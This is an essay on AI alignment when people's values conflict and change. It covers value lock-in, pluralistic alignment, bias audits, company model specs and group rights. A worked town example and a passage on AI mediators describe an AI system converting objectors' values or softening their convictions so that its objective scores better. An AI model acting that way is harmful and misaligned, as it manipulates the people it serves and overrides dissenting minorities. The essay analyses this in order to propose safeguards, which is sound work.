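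Dearnaley's main objection is that nobody could predict how people would think if they had grown up further together, because small errors in the forecast would grow. If errors doubled every five years, an error of 0.1 per cent would reach about 100 per cent in fifty years. Starting with information a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only another fifty years. The forecast would also have to include whatever future AI systems invented, and today's system couldn't work out those inventions much faster than the future ones would.

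This seems a good objection to long forecasts, but some uses of the idea don't require them. Nobody has to predict human culture in 2080 to conclude that Bob would reject the theories if he knew they were false. The proposal is much more usable for working out what better-informed people would want than for working out how whole societies would develop.

Even then, it would be difficult to check, because nobody can turn Bob into a perfectly informed, clear-headed version of himself and ask him what he wants. If a system claimed that a wiser Bob would agree with it, the actual Bob would have trouble proving it wrong. A system with this goal would therefore need to give reasons that Bob could examine, and someone would need the power to overrule it.

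### Locking values in at once

One of Dearnaley's critics thinks the answer to drift is value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values so that later people can't revise it. The critic wants a superintelligent system to do this immediately, but only for terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, and not for instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else.

Suppose a man wants all human beings to flourish, but believes that people of another race aren't fully human. He then gets to know some of them, gives up the belief and begins to care about their welfare. According to the critic, he has changed only an instrumental value, so locking his terminal values wouldn't have prevented the change. Learning facts can't give him a reason to change a terminal value, so if one does change, the cause is more like a blow to the head. He should want to prevent that,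 for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

This partly answers the objection that a lock in 1700 would have preserved slavery. Some slaveholders may have cared about humanity in general but been mistaken about who belonged to it, so they could still have changed their minds despite the lock. Others seem to have known that slaves were human beings who suffered and not to have cared, and a lock would have made their indifference permanent.

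The critic's argument also requires people to know which of their values are terminal. The critic suggests asking yourself why you want something and treating the value as terminal if you have no further reason. Dearnaley doubts that most people could do this reliably. The desire to eat can feel like an end in itself, but people spend hundreds of dollars a month on drugs that reduce it. Many Christians want to become better Christians, so one of their deepest aims is to change what they want.

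Helen might have the same trouble. She could say one day that she wants an exclusive marriage for its own sake, and the next that she wants it because she made a promise to God. If the system locked in her first answer, she would go on valuing exclusivity even if she lost her faith, but if it locked in her second, losing her faith could free her from it. A superintelligent system might understand her better than she understands herself, as the critic could say, but if it made a mistake, nobody could later correct it.

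Dearnaley rejects a complete lock and asks whether people could keep fixed only a few general features of human life that their descendants would always endorse. He has no settled list, but one candidate might be a rule that every change to human nature must stay reversible for fifty years. Later societies could accept this rule whatever else they valued, and people who regretted a change could undo it. The rule would help much less if a change also removed people's capacity to regret it.

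## How an AI could serve people whose values conflict

Keeping changes reversible doesn't settle how an AI system should serve people who disagree today. Helen wants her town to remain a place where couples promise to belong only to each other, and Maria wants the jealousy treatment. An AI system could help each of them separately, but sometimes it would have to take a side, for instance if the town asked it to write school lessons on marriage.

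### Principles that different people can accept

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI instead of trying to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if they found that theory, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so they would be imposing it on people who disagreed. Gabriel takes three suggestions for choosing principles fairly from political theory.

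One approach is to look for what the American philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Helen might oppose secretly drugging people because she believes her mind belongs to God, while Maria might oppose it because she believes her mind is her own. Gabriel's main candidate for such a consensus is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

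Human rights would protect Helen from treatment without her consent, but they might not do much else for her. Gabriel points out that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance and have less support. Shared words can also hide disagreement. He cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, the largest share of them written by companies. The review found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what these meant. Helen and Maria could both sign a statement in favour of human dignity and still disagree about whether the treatment violates it.

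Rawls also imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people in this position would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst off most. Someone who could turn out to be either Helen or Maria would have reason to protect both. But a devout person may object that setting her faith aside to choose fairly already treats it as one opinion among many.

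Social choice theory studies ways of combining people's views, such as voting. The results can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three equal groups rank three policies on the jealousy clinic:

- Group A prefers banning it to allowing it, and allowing it to subsidising it.
- Group B prefers allowing it to subsidising it, and subsidising it to banning it.
- Group C thinks everyone should be able to afford it or nobody should have it, so it prefers subsidising to banning, and banning to allowing.

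Two of the three groups prefer banning to allowing, two prefer allowing to subsidising, and two prefer subsidising to banning, so whichever option the town chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

Gabriel is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on the basic principles of an AI system, because people who have endorsed a principle have more reason to accept it as binding. But this process does little for a minority that loses every vote. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. The warning is sensible, but following it would let a later majority revise a principle that protects Helen.

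### A different standard for each job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the idea that an AI system should maximise the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. The idea has a well-known mathematical defence by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person's preferences, and the system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

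U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how good outcome x is by the first person's preferences, and w₁ is that person's weight. The proof assumes that people's preferences have no gaps, and it doesn't determine what the weights should be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate standards for its job. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant shouldn't harm others on its user's behalf. A good assistant would also admit uncertainty about what its user values and help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values develop without manipulating or restricting them.

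This could serve a traditional minority well. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can run its own, so Helen's congregation could have an AI marriage adviser that gives vows as much importance as its members do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also allow some people a veto, or give more weight to those a decision affects most.

Deciding which systems hardly affect outsiders is difficult. The clinic's adviser talks only to people who want the treatment, yet its success could close Helen's church. A congregation of 20 also has little to bargain with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this by asking that standards be justifiable to each person on grounds no one could reasonably reject. They also suggest that, when people can't agree, the standards should be the ones those people would have agreed on. Someone then has to estimate what Helen would have accepted, and that person gains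 much of the power that negotiation was supposed to share.

### Three kinds of pluralistic AI

Suppose Helen's adult daughter asks a chatbot whether she should have the treatment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways the chatbot's answer could reflect people's disagreement.

An "Overton pluralistic" system would present every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Helen's view would qualify in a town where 40 per cent share it, but the view of a sect with 200 members might not. Setting the threshold too low is also a problem, because the system could make a fringe claim look as well supported as any other.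 *Modular Pluralism*, an early attempt to build such a system, combined a general model with models of particular communities and used another to summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do all of this.

A "steerable" system would answer from whatever perspective the user chose, such as that of Helen's church. This gives a minority more than a mention in a list. But the designers still have to decide which perspectives to allow, and the system might produce a stereotype of a believer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that changing its answers on request doesn't show that a system represents the requested view faithfully.

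Checking an AI's verdicts may not be enough either. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured how closely models followed organisations' own ways of making decisions. In one field, models with very different scores reached the right decisions about equally often. An AI could therefore agree with Helen's minister on every familiar question because it had concluded that he dislikes new things, then advise against a new treatment he would welcome.

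A "distributional" system would give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 60 per cent of the town favoured the treatment, 60 per cent of the system's answers would too. That is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a strange way to advise the daughter, who would get her mother's view or Maria's at random. Someone also has to choose whether the population is the town, the country or the world, and this changes the answers, because Helen's view might be shared by 40 per cent of the town but only 1 per cent of the world.

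Helen would probably want a steerable system at home and an Overton pluralistic one at the town hall. Neither would stay reliable if it changed people's views while representing them. If its conversations changed the minds of ten of the town's 40 objectors, a faithful report of local opinion would shift from 60 to 40 to 70 to 30, and in time Helen's view could become too rare to count as a reasonable answer.

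### Whose values today's models express

Companies train chatbots partly on ratings of their answers. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this training fits models to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. They report evidence that standard training may make models less representative of the spread of opinion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the result of ignoring the problem a "Silicon Valley default".

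Most audits support that description. Rahman and colleagues summarise more than a dozen and report that the values in commercial models' output are close to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. The tendency persists when researchers reword the questions, translate them or give the model a persona. It can also spread to users' writing. When Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked Indians and Americans to write about cultural topics, they found that AI suggestions made the Indians write more like the Americans.

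A model with an American bias wouldn't necessarily favour Helen if she were American. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge models' answers to political questions, and both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left. Audits that compare a model with national averages can miss this kind of gap, because a congregation's values may be further from its own country's average than that average is from another country's.

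The size of the bias is uncertain. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that small changes in a survey's format could considerably alter a model's apparent cultural values. Models also respond to the people using them. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined about 300,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28 per cent of them, reframed those values in 7 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent. Helen might find that reassuring when she uses the chatbot, but her husband may also find it sympathetic if he asks whether she is being unreasonable.

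### Sixty people and forty

A system with no bias at all could still have a reason to change Helen's values. Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether to build its customs, schools and laws around the jealousy treatment. Sixty people would each gain 1 a year from this, and 40 would each lose 2:

60 × 1 − 40 × 2 = −20

A system that maximises the total should reject the change. But if it first converted the 40 so that they also gained 1 each, the total would be +100.

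The system would need to convert only seven of the 40 to make the total positive. Each conversion removes a loss of 2 and adds a gain of 1, so after k conversions the total is −20 + 3k. The other 33 would then lose 2 each because the system had changed their neighbours' minds. This is worse than altering one person to please him, since altering a few people here lets the system overrule everyone who still objects.

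Giving priority to the worst off doesn't help, because it also favours conversion. If the town stays as it is, everyone scores 0. If it changes, the worst-off person scores −2, but if the system also converts all the objectors, the worst-off person scores 1.

The table compares four rules. In its last column, 15 of the 40 people change their minds on their own after arguing with friends, and the total measured by present values is 75 − 50 = +25.

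| Rule | Nobody changes | The AI converts all 40 | 15 change their own minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve current values | Reject (−20) | Accept (+100) | Accept (+25) |
| Serve the original values | Reject (−20) | Reject (−20) | Reject (−20) |
| Require everyone's acceptance | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Discount values the AI produced | Reject (−20) | Reject (−20) | Accept (+25) |

Serving current values gives the minority almost no protection from a system that plans ahead. As with Bob, enough years of later satisfaction would outweigh any distress the conversion caused.

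Serving people's original values removes the system's incentive to change them, because it gets no credit for doing so. But this approach also ignores the new values of the 15 people who changed their own minds, and would do so even if the whole town came to share those values.

Requiring everyone's acceptance gives Helen a veto, so converting seven people would achieve nothing. The majority couldn't compensate her side either, because the 60 gain 60 between them and the 40 would need 80 to be no worse off. But a system pursuing the change would now have to convert every objector, and the final few might face enormous pressure. The rule also favours whatever already exists. If the town had been built around the treatment a century ago, one contented resident could stop the other 99 from going back.

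Only one of the four rules, discounting values that the AI produced, treats the two kinds of change differently. It works only if the converted people's earlier values are put back into the calculation. If those people are simply left out, the total is +60, and the system can win by converting its opponents even though their new views aren't counted.

It also requires someone to decide how much of each conversion the AI caused. Suppose officials conclude that it caused half, and count each converted person half by her old values and half by her new ones. Each converted person then scores −0.5, and the total is 60 − 20 = +40. The total becomes negative only if they attribute more than five sixths of each conversion to the AI. If everyone in town has been talking to AI systems for years, those systems may also have caused some of the 60 supporters' enthusiasm.

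I think the discounting rule gets closest to what matters, but nobody could apply it accurately in a real town. It also doesn't protect the 25 people who still object in the last column, who need rights that don't depend on the total.

### A duty not to alter people to ease agreement

A simpler safeguard would forbid an AI system from changing people's values to make agreement easier. Nobody would have to calculate how much of each conversion to blame on the system. Maria and her friends could still argue with Helen. The rule should protect Maria as well, since a system could also end the town's dispute by talking the 60 out of wanting the treatment.

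When an AI's job is to produce agreement, it is hard to separate serving people's values from changing them. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator that read people's opinions on British political questions and wrote statements for the group to endorse. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. That may have happened because they understood each other better, which an AI should be free to help them do. But rewarding a mediator for agreement can reward it for softening people's convictions as well as for finding better wording. Designers could reduce that incentive by scoring each statement against the opinions people gave before they used the mediator.

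A rule about the system's aims would also not cover accidental influence. The chatbots that briefly shifted people's priorities in the study by Rahman and colleagues were instructed not to advocate any value. A town would therefore need to measure people's values before and after they use a mediator, and again some weeks later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, and says that by "good values" it doesn't mean a fixed set of correct values. In the January 2026 version, it asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, to keep its opinions on the most divisive ones to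 itself.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Another of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

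Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should be objective by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one because it guesses that they would like to hear it. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision and should still get both sides' arguments. This resembles an Overton pluralistic system that becomes steerable on request. (These documents describe aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models don't fully live up to the new version.)

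Neither company's general principles settle what to do when someone asks for help changing her own desires. In an example from the Model Spec, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate pudding. According to Clubic, the model should ask him once whether he wants to make an exception and order the pudding if he says yes, so his present wish takes priority over his earlier one.

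That seems right when only a pudding is at stake. But suppose Helen, exhausted by jealousy, asks a chatbot to talk her out of it a little every evening for a year. Asking her after six months whether she wants to continue would have the same weakness as Maria's yearly consent. If she had told the chatbot at the start to ignore any later objections, the example suggests that it should listen to them anyway. That would protect her from being trapped but defeat the purpose of binding herself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

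Anthropic's principles can also conflict here, because the company wants Claude both to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them and to care about their deeper interests. If Avi asks for help suppressing his attraction to men, respecting his decision may conflict with concern about the harm of conversion practices. It is also unclear whether people can consent to influence that would otherwise be manipulation, such as flattery or repetition designed to work without their noticing.

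OpenAI's model is also supposed to follow relevant social norms, but the norms of Avi's yeshiva and those of his cousin's liberal friends would support opposite requests. A cautious chatbot could ask both men who else wanted the change, tell them what is known about the risks, and return to the question from time to time, but it would still need some view about which changes to help with.

### Communities that govern themselves

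The town could avoid many of these decisions by splitting in two. If the 60 built a town around the treatment and the 40 kept the old one, the 60 would gain 1 each and the 40 would lose nothing, for a total of +60. Converting everyone would total +100, so leaving the minority as they are gives up 40. The real loss would be larger, because some married couples would have one spouse on each side.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends something like this in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a group of islands, each with its own rules and an authority that depends on people being free to leave. He would let a community live by illiberal rules, because he thinks a state that forced every group to be liberal would violate freedom of conscience. Of all the proposals, his would give Helen's congregation the most control over its own life and the least help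 to a member who wanted to stay and change the rules.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, offers minorities less. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. He thinks liberals can accept many external protections but should reject internal restrictions on basic liberties. (He is much more reluctant to have outsiders impose liberal rules by force.)

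Kymlicka's distinction is useful for judging a community's own AI system. The congregation could reasonably ask for an adviser that knows its scriptures and doesn't advertise the clinic. An adviser that reported doubters to the minister, or hid the address of a women's refuge, would impose an internal restriction. If an adult asks the system not to mention the treatment, the case is harder to classify because she is restricting herself. She should at least be able to remove the filter without anyone else's permission.

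The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that group rights can strengthen the men who already control the group. Many traditions have strict rules about marriage, sex and children, so a woman may feel the effects of group autonomy mainly at home. In a 2002 article, Okin added that the right to leave a group may be least useful to the members who most need it. Girls in some communities get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn to see leaving as unthinkable.

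Technology could make that last problem much worse. A community that gave its members a drug for permanent devotion might never lose anyone, even though they would all keep the formal right to leave. Kukathas could object that secret drugging violates freedom of conscience. He would have more trouble objecting if a woman of 20 took the drug willingly and never again wanted to leave, or if a town had been treated and nobody there could still understand why Helen's congregation mattered.

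A right to leave would therefore have to include some protection for the ability to want to leave. For instance, a community could let adults take a devotion drug that wears off, and ensure that they spend some time each year without it. Someone who left after a longer-lasting treatment might need help reversing it, as well as money and a place to live. They would also need another community willing to take them, which Helen would struggle to find if every town had chosen the treatment.

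### Who speaks for children

Children can't use a right to leave their community, so the disagreement over them is sharp. Kukathas would let parents and communities make most decisions for them. Kymlicka's concern for individual freedom suggests that children should learn about other ways of living. Okin thought negotiations over group rights should include the group's women, especially young women, because older women may have come to defend the rules they grew up under.

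In a 1980 essay, Feinberg argued that a child has a "right to an open future". Her parents can destroy some of her adult freedoms before she is old enough to use them. By this argument, Helen and Maria may each teach a daughter their own view of marriage, but neither may have the daughter permanently altered to fit it.

No upbringing keeps every future open, and waiting can also rule out options. If the treatment worked only before the age of ten, postponing the decision until the girl was 18 would mean she could never have it. There would still be a good case for waiting, because she could work on ordinary jealousy as an adult, as Priya did, whereas a permanent treatment might leave her with no reason to reconsider. The case would be weaker for a child whose jealousy was so extreme that it was already wrecking her life.

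An AI system could listen to children as well as to their parents, and a 15-year-old girl might tell it things she would never tell her minister. But if it had been her tutor and companion since she was four, what she told it would partly reflect its own influence on her. A person from outside the family, the community and the company that made the system would be a safer choice to speak for her.

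The 60 and 40 were all adults. If their town treated every baby at birth, it could reach +100 within a lifetime without converting anyone, because the original objectors would die and contented children would replace them. None of the four rules clearly prevents this. A newborn has no original values to serve and can't refuse the treatment. If the system discounts the values it produced in her, she has no earlier ones to count instead.
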